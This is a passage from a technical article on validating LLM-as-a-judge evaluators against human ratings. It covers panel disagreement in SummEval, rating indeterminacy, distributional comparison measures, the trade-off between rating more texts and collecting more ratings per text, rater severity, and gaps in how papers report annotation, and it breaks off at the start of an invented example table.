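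The 77% figure is how often two researchers agree with each other, and a judge could match a researcher's labels more often than that. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if every researcher had the same chance of picking the better proposal in every pair, that chance would have to be about 87% to produce 77% agreement. A judge that always picked the better proposal would then match about 87% of the labels.

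## When groups of raters disagree systematically

The ceiling is calculated on the assumption that every text has one true score and that raters' scores vary randomly around it. If two groups of raters consistently want different things from a text, each group has its own true score. Adding raters from one group makes that group's average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the other group's.

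### One judge, two panels

Narayanan tested how such a split affects an automatic judge. Fabbri and colleagues had released the ratings of SummEval's three experts and five crowd workers separately, so each of the 1,600 summaries has a mean rating from each panel. They had already noticed that the two sets of means were almost uncorrelated.

Narayanan used six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, to score every summary from 1 to 5. Each score was the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each. The table shows Pearson correlations for the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters.

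| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One worker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The gap between the two panels would probably remain with a stronger judge, because the experts' average ratings predicted the crowd's no better than this judge did. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, which is 64 times the size, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

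Rating noise can't explain the gap either. For coherence, the mean of three experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.79 and the mean of five workers' ratings 0.83, so the ceilings on the judge's correlation with them are 0.89 and 0.91. The judge reached 64% of the first ceiling and 3% of the second. Correcting for noise in both panels raises the correlation between them only from 0.040 to about 0.05 (0.040 / (0.89 × 0.91)).

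When two groups' true scores are almost unrelated, no judge can come near the noise ceiling for both groups. If the groups' true scores correlate at c, a judge that does equally well with both can correlate with each group's true scores at no more than √[(1 + c)/2]. When c is 0.05, this limit is 0.72. Noise in the ratings lowers it to 0.64 for the experts' averages and 0.66 for the crowd's.

### What the two panels responded to

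Narayanan then calculated how much of the variance in each panel's averages lay between the 16 summarization systems, and how much lay between the 100 news articles. This share is called η² (eta squared):

η² = Σ n(Ȳg − Ȳ)² / Σ(Ȳᵢ − Ȳ)²

Ȳg is the average score of one system's summaries (or one article's), n is the number of summaries in that group, Ȳᵢ is the panel's mean score for a single summary, and Ȳ is the average over all summaries. Even random scores would produce small differences between groups, with an expected η² of 15/1,599 for systems and 99/1,599 for articles. The ranges below cover the four criteria.

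| Scores | Variance between systems | Variance between articles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| Judge | 32% to 45% | 13% to 18% |
| Experts | 18% to 34% | 5% to 23% |
| Crowd | 0.6% to 1.2% | 11% to 16% |

SummEval is mainly used to compare summarization systems, but the crowd workers' average scores show no detectable difference between them. This isn't true of crowd ratings in general. In the counter-narrative study, differences between the three generators accounted for about 64% of the variance in the workers' average scores.

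Narayanan checked several explanations for the disagreement. Each worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers weren't clicking at random. Their overall averages correlated at only 0.07 with the experts', so they weren't simply rating overall quality under four different names. They weren't rating length either, because its correlations with their scores were between −0.01 and 0.09.

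Source articles explain only 5% to 10% of the variance in the crowd's ratings, after subtracting what chance would produce, although Narayanan describes the ratings as varying mainly by article. Rating noise explains another 17% or 18%. The remaining three quarters is agreement among the workers about particular summaries, and nothing that Narayanan measured accounts for it.

One possible cause is a clerical error. If someone had matched the crowd's ratings to the right articles but the wrong summaries, the workers would still agree with one another, and some articles would still score higher than others. But the ratings would be almost unrelated to the systems, the summaries' length or the experts' opinions. Narayanan confirmed that the data had the right number of ratings and reproduced the published values of Krippendorff's alpha, but neither check would reveal this error. Nobody has shown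 that it happened. If it did, we could learn little about crowd workers from the study, but it would be an even stronger warning about reliability scores, since ratings matched to the wrong summaries would have scored 0.83.

The experts also had a second round in which they saw one another's scores, while the crowd workers did not. But that difference doesn't explain why the crowd's scores fail to distinguish the systems. Narayanan leaves the cause open and warns against reading the result as evidence that crowd work is poor. The workers were screened native English speakers who earned about $12 an hour.

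The result also comes from one dataset. Narayanan looked for others among 13 resources that researchers use to validate judges, and found none that allowed the same test on individual texts. Most have only one identifiable group of raters, or their published ratings no longer show who gave them.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely another panel of the same kind would reproduce the averages, and validity is how well the averages measure the quality researchers meant to measure. When researchers put a home-video show in the same category of violence as a crime series, their measure had high reliability but low validity.

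The ceiling depends only on reliability, so dividing a judge's correlation by it can't show that a panel measured the wrong thing. Narayanan suggests calculating η² for whatever the ratings are supposed to compare. If a panel's averages don't differ between systems that clearly do differ, they can't validate a judge meant to rank systems. Passing this check is much less conclusive than failing it. In SummEval, 34% of the variance in log summary length lies between systems, so a panel that rated only length would pass easily.

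Evidence that ratings are valid has to come from outside the panel, such as from people with more expertise or a different way of measuring the same quality. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) used both for machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators marked every error in ten translations of each text in the 2020 WMT test sets, including some human translations. A major error took off 5 points, most minor errors took off 1, and a passage too garbled to analyze took off 25. Other professionals and a group of crowd workers rated the same translations from 0 to 6, which separates the effect of who rates from the effect of how they rate.

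The table shows how some of the Chinese-to-English translations ranked.

| Translation | Professionals, marking errors | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Human B | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| VolcTrans | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| THUNLP | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepMind | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Online-B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two groups of professionals produced nearly the same ranking, even though they used different methods. The crowd workers used the same scale as one of those groups, but the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of all ten translations is only about 0.33. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the crowd's average scores all lay between 4.83 and 5.11. For translations from English to German, the same correlation is 0.94, so crowd workers don't always rank translations differently from professionals.

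Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers favor literal translations, which are easier to check. One of the human translations into German was a deliberately free paraphrase. Both groups of professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth.

The choice of panel also changed how well automatic metrics appeared to perform. For English to German, the metrics' average system-level correlation was 0.54 with WMT's official human scores and 0.88 with the professionals' error scores. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.32 and 0.55. Almost every metric agreed with the professionals more closely than WMT's human scores did. Crowd work doesn't fully explain these differences, because WMT had used researchers and translators for German, and its rating method differed from the professionals' for both language pairs.

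### When opinion splits within one panel

Groups can also disagree within a single panel, and averaging hides their disagreement. A reply rated 1, 1, 5 and 5 has the same mean as one rated 3, 3, 3 and 3. If 400 people split evenly between 1 and 5, the mean of 3 would have a standard error of only 0.1 points, although nobody gave the reply a 3.

Suppose half of the raters enjoy sarcasm and half dislike it. A sarcastic reply gets 5s from the first half and 1s from the second, and an earnest reply gets the reverse, so both average 3. In a study made up of such replies, every population average would be the same and the ceiling would be zero, even though a judge given each rater's taste could predict every rating.

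Mixed answers may come from two groups that disagree, or from raters who are each torn between two answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines texts for which one rater finds several ratings reasonable. This happens when the text lacks context or the criterion is vague. Most studies use forced choice, which makes the rater pick one rating anyway. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which includes every rating the person would accept.

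Forcing raters to pick one answer can make the worse judge look better. In this invented example, people and two judges decide whether a comment is toxic. Each judge answers many times, so its answers can be given as percentages, like the people's.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Say "toxic" when forced | Would accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
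| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

When both answers seem reasonable, people choose each equally often, while judge 1 always chooses "not toxic". Judge 1's assessments of which answers are reasonable match people's exactly, but judge 2 matches their forced choices better. A moderator who wants to hide any comment that at least half of readers could reasonably call toxic would hide this one. Judge 1's assessments would lead to the same decision, while judge 2's would leave the comment up.

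Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the response sets from forced choices only if raters have instructions for what to do when several answers seem right. Without those instructions, infinitely many sets of opinions fit the same forced choices. Adding a "maybe" option with a clear rule for using it would be enough to fix this.

Guerdan and colleagues then compared ways of choosing a judge on 11 rating tasks, including the SummEval criteria. They report that, among nine commercial language models, the judge that looked best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse than the one their response-set method picked. In an earlier version of the experiment, with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge on a toxicity task by response sets but second worst by forced choice.

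These rankings rest on an assumption about human raters. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the raters' response sets, though they had real ones for the models. They varied the chance that a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in the models. For fluency in SummEval, that chance ran from 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the model. When they assumed low values for people, comparing the full distributions of forced choices selected judges nearly as good as those selected using response sets. Response sets had a larger advantage once the chance passed about 0.2 to 0.3. Nobody knows where crowd workers fall on this range, but a study could find out by collecting both forced choices and response sets for part of its data. In the simulations, collecting both for 100 texts was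 enough to recover most of the benefit of response sets.

### Comparing whole distributions

To keep a split visible, researchers can replace the average with a soft label, which is the share of raters who gave each rating. The soft label for 1, 1, 5 and 5 is 50% ones and 50% fives. Researchers then need a measure of how far a judge's distribution is from the human one.

Elangovan and colleagues propose the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a supplement to correlation. If P is the human distribution, M is the judge's and Q is the average of the two, it is:

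JS = ½ Σ P(c) · log₂[P(c)/Q(c)] + ½ Σ M(c) · log₂[M(c)/Q(c)]

The sums run over the possible ratings c, leaving out any with a share of zero. The result is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no rating in common.

Three ratings are too few to show the distribution for a single text, so Elangovan and colleagues calculate a binned version:

1. Group the texts by their median human rating.
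2. In each group, pool all the human ratings into one distribution and all the judge's ratings into another.
3. Calculate the divergence between the two.
4. Average the results, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the texts.

The five texts from the start can serve as a small example, because each has a different median and forms its own group. Suppose a judge always gives the median. For text B, people gave a 1, a 2 and a 3, while the judge gives only 2s, so the average distribution Q is 1/6 ones, 2/3 twos and 1/6 threes. The human half of the formula is ⅓ · log₂2 + ⅓ · log₂½ + ⅓ · log₂2 = 0.33, and the judge's half is log₂1.5 = 0.58. Their average is 0.46.

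| Text | Human ratings | Judge | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| C | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 0.46 | 1.33 |
| D | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| E | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.28 | 0.53 |

This judge's correlation with the panel means is 1, but its divergence of 0.28 shows that it misses the disagreement about B, C and D.

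The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for B and C, although people's ratings were twice as far apart on C, because the formula treats ratings as separate categories and ignores the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance in the last column includes that distance. It is the average number of points the human ratings would have to move to match the judge's. For text C, a third of the human ratings would move up two points and a third would move down two, which gives 4/3.

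Pooling texts can also hide errors. Suppose people rate one text 3, 3, 3 and another 1, 3, 5, so that both have a median of 3. A judge that swapped the two sets of ratings would get a perfect score of 0, because the pooled ratings would be identical. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that large errors on individual texts may not show up, which is one more reason to stratify the results.

On the SummEval coherence ratings, the divergence from the experts was 0.36 for Mistral Large, 0.39 for G-Eval (a judge based on GPT-4), and 0.51 for Claude 3 Sonnet. The new measure ranked the three judges in the same order as Spearman correlation. Unlike the correlations, the distributions also showed that Mistral Large never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

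### How few ratings blur a distribution

Estimating a distribution takes more ratings than estimating an average. If a population is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, three randomly chosen people will still all agree a quarter of the time. Even a judge that correctly predicted 50% for each answer would seem wrong when scored against three people. The sum of its absolute errors on the two answers would be 1 when they all agree and 1/3 when they don't, which averages 0.5. With five people, the average is still about 0.38. Measures that compare distributions therefore have a noise floor, just as the error from the panel mean does.

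*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how uncertain estimates of the limits on prediction accuracy can be. GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labeled with emotions, has an average of 3.4 annotators per comment. For a version with seven classes of emotion, the estimated lowest error rate that any program could achieve was between 26% and 39%, depending on the statistical method. Some of the disagreement also comes from carelessness, which a soft label preserves along with real differences of opinion.

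### Whether judges can predict disagreement

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition tested programs on four datasets covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence implies another (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). In one task, programs predicted the distribution of ratings for each item. In the other, they predicted each annotator's rating.

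The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model many examples of a person's earlier ratings and had it predict the next one. The simple baseline in this table always gives the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data. Lower figures are better.

| Task | Opt-ICL | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm from 1 to 6, distribution (Wasserstein distance) | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Sarcasm, individuals (average error as a share of the scale) | 16% | 24% |
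| Irony, yes or no, distribution (Manhattan distance) | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Irony, individuals (wrong answers) | 29% | 32% |

The Manhattan distance adds up the errors on each answer. The irony posts had about five annotators each, so part of the 0.42 distance is noise that no program could have avoided. Predicting how individual annotators would answer was harder. Opt-ICL was the only program that did significantly better than the baseline on the irony posts, which had 506 annotators in total.

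The three best programs first predicted each annotator's answers, then combined the predictions into a distribution. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which chose ten of each annotator's past answers as examples. Such examples greatly improved Opt-ICL's predictions, while age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. But every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, whereas a crowd study that recruits new people for each task has no past answers to learn from.

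Without such examples, language models seem better at recognizing which texts divide people than at predicting how people will divide. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models agreed much less with people on texts that divided the human coders, and also less with one another. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "unknown or hard to say" about legal opinions, and they were less certain about questions that split the three human annotators.

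Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, measured separately how well models predict which items people disagree about and which side is larger. They asked models what share of people would label a post as hateful or emotional, or would prefer one chatbot answer to another. If the share is p, the variance of people's answers is p(1 − p). Correlating the predicted variances with the actual ones shows whether a model can identify contested items, but not whether it can identify the larger side, since shares of 20% and 80% have the same variance. They therefore also measured the average gap between the predicted and actual shares.

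Models trained to reason through problems with a single verifiable answer were worse at this. On the most contested items, they had a smaller gap than ordinary chat models of the same size in only 18% of comparisons. But asking the ordinary models to think step by step helped in 70% of comparisons. The models were from the DeepSeek-R1 generation, so the result may not hold for current ones.

The way of asking mattered even more. Asking the model directly what share of people would choose a label worked better than running it ten times and counting its answers in 95% of comparisons of the variance correlation and 98% of comparisons of the gap on contested items, so ten runs of one model are a poor substitute for ten people. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that models can get the usual label right without reproducing people's uncertainty, and proposes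 ways to calibrate the models.

Disputed items can still make an automatic judge look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined this on three benchmarks, which include summaries of computer code and descriptions of code changes. When the target was a single label pooled from several people, the judges often seemed to match or beat human raters on disputed items. But people did better overall on all three benchmarks once they were measured against the same kind of target.

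### One number or the whole distribution

One argument for averaging is that a team choosing which of two systems to release must reduce many opinions to one decision. The mean has the smallest average squared distance from the ratings of any single number, and researchers can estimate it from a few ratings per text. Disagreement over individual texts may also matter little when comparing systems, if it affects both equally.

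Leonardelli and colleagues belong to a research tradition that rejects this approach for subjective tasks because it treats differing interpretations as errors to reconcile. An average also involves a hidden choice about how much each group's opinion counts. A reply that gets 5s from one group and 1s from another averages 3 if the study recruits both groups equally, but 2 if three quarters of the workers come from the second group. This can happen even when the workers' answers are perfectly reliable. For a decision such as whether to show a reply to everyone, the fact that a quarter of readers would find it insulting may matter more than the mean.

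Keeping every rating also has a weakness, because some labels are mistakes. For this reason, even Kraus and Kroll, who want to preserve differences of belief, reject the view that all answers to a subjective question are equally valid.

Much of the conflict is about when to average. Guerdan and colleagues want the person using a judge to decide how to resolve doubtful cases, since a moderator and a researcher may need different rules. That person can average the individual ratings at any time but can't recover them from an average. Some datasets limit this choice by leaving out ratings. According to Narayanan, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of ratings of chatbot answers, include only the three ratings that agree most out of as many as five, which makes the raters look more reliable than they were.

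## How many texts and how many workers per text

A study with a budget for 540 ratings could collect one rating for each of 540 texts or three for each of 180. The first design gives a more precise estimate of a system's average rating, but only the second lets researchers measure how much workers disagree about the same text.

### Estimating a system's average

A system's average score is uncertain because the study covers only some of the texts the system could write, and because each rating contains error. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average over N texts with K ratings each is:

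σT²/N + σe²/(NK) = (K·σT² + σe²)/(NK)

When the total number of ratings, NK, is fixed, the variance grows with K, the number of ratings per text, so one rating per text is best. Rating a new text reduces both the rating error and the uncertainty from sampling texts, while rating the same text again reduces only the rating error.

The opposition ratings in the counter-narrative study imply a true-score variance of about 1.33 and an error variance of about 0.64. If one system's replies varied that much, 540 ratings would give these standard errors:

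| Ratings per text, K | Texts, N | Standard error, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 270 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 180 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 108 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 54 | 0.16 |

With three ratings per text, the study would need about 1,270 ratings to match the precision of 540 single ones.

The calculation assumes that a new text costs no more than another rating. This is realistic for short generated replies, but not if someone has to hold a long conversation to produce each text. If a text costs c times as much as a rating, going from K to K + 1 ratings per text is worthwhile when c exceeds K(K + 1)·σT²/σe². For opposition, a second rating is worthwhile if a text costs more than about 4 times as much as a rating, and a third if it costs more than about 12 times as much.

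One label per text is also usually best for choosing the better of two programs that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply is toxic. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves this for large enough budgets, assuming that each worker is more likely to be right than wrong. Replacing single labels with the majority of three increases the better program's expected lead by a factor of at most 1.5, because the labels are more accurate. Labeling three times as many texts instead makes the lead √3, or about 1.73, times as large relative to chance variation. A search through nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception for smaller budgets. The result can fail if new texts are expensive or if label errors systematically favor the worse program.

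*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) supports the same conclusion with real ratings. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems, with three translators for each translation. The researchers drew many smaller studies from these data and measured how often a second study gave the same order for every pair of systems that the first had found significantly different. For the same number of ratings, one rating per translation gave more repeatable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. Riley and colleagues caution that this may not apply to non-experts. In the formula, however, larger errors don't change the best K, as long as the errors are independent.

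### Validating a judge text by text

One rating per text is a poor basis for validating an automatic judge. Worker disagreement puts a ceiling on how closely the judge can match the ratings, and that ceiling is lowest when each text has only one rating. Researchers also can't estimate the ceiling, because they can't tell a worker's error from a real difference between texts.

To find how many ratings a chosen ceiling c requires, we set the panel reliability in the Spearman–Brown formula to c² and solve for K:

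K = c²(1 − ρ1) / [ρ1(1 − c²)]

| Single-rater reliability, ρ1 | Ceiling of 0.80 | Ceiling of 0.90 | Ceiling of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8 | 18 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The figures are rounded up to whole ratings. For the replies to hate speech, reaching a ceiling of 0.90 takes three ratings for opposition but eight for fluency, so a study that measures both needs enough ratings for fluency, the less reliable of the two. Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Graham, Baldwin and Mathur, which concluded that evaluating a single translation takes at least 15 crowd ratings.

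Subjective ratings can require many workers per item. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, two people who rated the safety of the same street image differed by 1.17 points on average on a five-point scale, and the estimated reliability of one rating was only 0.138. The ceiling is therefore about 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty, and reaching 0.90 would take 27 ratings.

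This curve may be too low because it uses the average of 7.4 ratings for every image, although 16 images had about 64 each and most of the others had about five. Using five in the calculation raises the single-rating reliability to 0.18 and the three ceilings to 0.43, 0.83 and 0.90.

Collecting more ratings per text raises the ceiling, but it doesn't improve the judge, and it leaves less money for texts. Validation depends on how precisely a study estimates the judge's correlation with the true scores. The next table gives the approximate standard error of that estimate for 540 ratings and a judge whose true correlation is 0.70. It assumes normally distributed errors and includes the uncertainty in the ceiling.

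| Single-rater reliability | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.138 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Two or three ratings per text are enough when single ratings are at least moderately reliable. For ratings as noisy as those of the street images, the best number is about seven. With more ratings per text, the study has too few texts to estimate any correlation well.

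A study that has to estimate both a system's average and the noise in the ratings can collect several ratings for some texts and one for the rest. With 540 ratings, it could collect three for each of 80 randomly chosen texts and one for each of 300 others. For opposition, the system's average would then have a standard error of 0.07, and the repeated ratings of the 80 texts could be used to estimate the noise.

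### Why some simulations recommend dozens of raters

Some recent research recommends far more ratings per text. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to five collections of human labels. The simulator generated answers from a crowd, from a model A that answers like the crowd, and from a model B that is a distorted copy of A. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 to find the smallest total at which a statistical test could detect that A was better. The table shows that total for one level of distortion, and the K that gave the clearest result. Accuracy compares each model's most common answer with the crowd's, while total variation measures the distance between each model's whole distribution of answers and the crowd's.

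| Labels | Accuracy: ratings needed | Best K | Total variation: ratings needed | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best, except when there were 12 labels to choose from. For total variation, many ratings per item were better, because a few reveal little about a distribution. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often require more than ten. It also reports that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if researchers choose the number of ratings per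 item to suit the measure.

The largest panels in the table cover too few texts to be practical. A thousand ratings at 120 per comment cover only eight comments, and 250 at 240 per tweet cover one. That can be enough to detect a simulated distortion, but real systems do better on some kinds of text than on others, and eight comments can't represent every kind. In the same simulations, much smaller panels were better when the aim was a narrow confidence interval rather than a low p-value. With that aim, the best K for total variation was between 1 and 8 on all five collections.

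For numerical ratings too, whether it is better to add items or ratings per item depends on the measure. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that extra ratings per item helped more than extra items when they compared models by mean absolute error. Even with 1,000 items, comparisons by that measure needed at least 25 ratings per item. Extra items helped more when they counted how often each model came closer to the human average, because a small change in an average rarely changes which model is closer.

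These simulations probably overstate the benefit of a large K for testing an ordinary automatic judge, which scores each text once. Each simulated model gave K answers per item, so a larger K made the models' averages more stable as well as the crowd's. With an ordinary judge, a larger K stabilizes only the crowd's average.

### Deciding who rates which texts

The formulas so far assume that each rating has an independent error, but a worker who rates 100 texts applies the same severity to all of them. If R workers share the ratings equally, their severity adds σS²/R to the variance of a system's average, where σS² is the variance of severity across workers. This term doesn't depend on the number of texts, so adding texts can't reduce it.

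Suppose that 0.15 of the error variance of 0.64 for opposition comes from severity, and that each text gets one rating. The standard errors, in stars, are then:

| Workers | 540 texts | 1,080 texts |
|---|---|---|
| A different worker for each text | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 13 workers | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 workers | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With five workers, doubling the number of texts would barely help. Recruiting more workers would help, but each one also needs practice. The English teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study needed 10 to 20 stories. For 540 ratings, 27 workers with 20 texts each would be a reasonable compromise.

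Comparisons between systems are easier to protect from differences in workers' severity, which cancel out if every worker rates each system equally often. The average of several workers' ratings is also more reliable when the same workers rate every text, but the gain can be modest. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating how well language learners' responses suit a social situation, gives a worked example in which the average of three people's ratings has a reliability of 0.87 if the same three rate every text. The tutorial's variances imply a reliability of 0.83 if a new group of three rates each text.

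Riley and colleagues tested several ways of assigning translations to the translators who rated them. When one translator rated every system's version of a document, the rankings of English-to-German systems were about twice as repeatable as when the researchers assigned translations without restriction. Another advantage of this design is that a translator's dislike of a particular document affects all the systems. Giving each translator the same number of translations from every system, but from different documents, also made the rankings more repeatable, though generally by less.

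It was less clear whether translators should do equal shares of the work. Equal shares gave more repeatable rankings for German, but very unequal shares gave more repeatable rankings for Chinese. A ranking that depends mostly on one person can be repeatable because that person's preferences are consistent, so repeatability alone does not justify relying on a few workers. Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares, along with training and clear guidelines.

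Ignoring who gave each rating can also make a planned study look more powerful than it is. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used the toxicity collection, in which the same people rated batches of 20 comments. They resampled the ratings first as if each comment had its own raters, then with the same raters across a batch. Keeping track of the raters increased the number of ratings needed for the accuracy comparison from 500 to 2,500, though one rating per comment was still best. For the average error in the distribution of labels, the total needed rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20. But each comment had only five real raters, so the simulated panels of 20 included the same people several times. The study is therefore stronger evidence for tracking raters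 across comments than for collecting 20 ratings per comment.

Researchers can remove some severity differences after collecting the ratings. One method converts each worker's ratings to z-scores by subtracting the worker's average and dividing by the worker's standard deviation. This made the translation rankings more repeatable, especially when the assignment had been poor. It works badly for a worker who rated only two texts, and it is unfair to a system whose texts went mostly to workers who saw only good ones. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes an alternative for hate-speech ratings, a many-facet Rasch model that estimates each rater's severity and each comment's hatefulness together. Such a model can account for workers having seen different texts, but only if their assignments overlap enough to connect them.

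### When a better question is worth more than extra workers

If workers disagree because a criterion is vague, defining it may cost less than hiring more people. The Spearman–Brown formula allows a direct comparison. Raising single-rater reliability from a to b is worth as much as multiplying the number of workers by:

b(1 − a) / [a(1 − b)]

Raising agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 by clarifying a criterion improves reliability as much as collecting 1.9 times as many ratings, so three ratings with the clearer criterion are about as reliable as five or six with the vague one. The SummEval experts' alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after their second round, which is equivalent to 3.5 times as many ratings, or ten or eleven experts instead of three. The true gain was probably smaller because the experts had seen one another's scores.

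A clearer criterion can also correct a misreading that most workers share, which adding workers would not fix. Researchers can test a new definition by having separate groups rate the same 50 texts, one with the old wording and one with the new, then comparing how much the workers within each group disagree. They should also read some of the texts whose scores changed, since a narrower definition can raise agreement by leaving out part of what the study was meant to measure.

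Showing texts side by side can help even more for comparing systems. In Karpinska and colleagues' experiment, it widened the gap in relevance ratings between human-written stories and GPT-2's from at most 0.27 points to 0.79. The number of ratings needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so if ratings are equally spread out in both designs, the side-by-side design needs less than an eighth as many. Adding workers to the original design would have measured the small gap more precisely without widening it.

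The evidence doesn't show how much of this benefit depends on asking workers to choose a winner. Karpinska's workers still gave each story a score, and *RankME*, which found comparisons more consistent than traditional ratings, also changed the rating scale. The translators in Riley and colleagues' study scored one translation at a time, yet their rankings became more repeatable when the same person rated every version. Some of the advantage of comparison therefore comes from having the same person judge both texts.

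Asking workers to pick the better of two texts becomes expensive with many systems. Three systems give three pairs for each input, but 15 give 105. The better text may still be bad, so a team that needs to know whether replies are polite enough to publish also has to ask for ratings.

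## How to report annotator spread beside mean scores

Most papers on text generation report an average human score but little about how much the ratings varied. According to *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), authors often name the criteria and the number of evaluators, then go straight to tables of mean ratings. Readers can't use such a table to estimate the ceiling on an automatic judge's performance, or to distinguish texts that everyone found mediocre from texts the raters disagreed about.

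### What papers report now

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers in which people had evaluated generated text. The papers used more than 200 terms for the qualities that people rated. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) found uneven reporting in machine learning papers that classified tweets. Many of those papers didn't say who had labeled their data.

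More recent papers still leave out a lot. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 computational linguistics conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts.

| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Number of texts used to calculate agreement | 17% |
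| Standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval | 10% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

Mei and colleagues counted a detail as reported even if a paper mentioned it only briefly, so the share of papers with adequate information is probably lower than they found. Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covered more papers by using a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details. On a test set, the model matched the agreed answers about as well as two people matched each other. The audit covers 2,667 rating and labeling tasks from 1,603 papers.

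| Detail | Tasks, 2018–2021 | Tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of raters | 49% | 68% |
| Raters per item | 69% | 63% |
| Items per rater | 16% | 25% |
| Any measure of agreement | 34% | 42% |

Some of the tasks without a measure of agreement had only one rater, so they had no agreement to report. Reporting was consistently worse when people evaluated a model's output than when they built a dataset.

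Neither audit checked whether papers published the individual ratings.

### A poor table and a better one

In this invented study, two systems each wrote 50 replies to different hateful posts. The same four workers, A to D, rated all 100 replies for opposition from 1 to 5, and an automatic judge also scored them. The replies received only six patterns of ratings, which keeps the arithmetic short.

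| Ratings from A, B, C, D | Mean | Variance | Judge's score | Replies by system X | Replies by system Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
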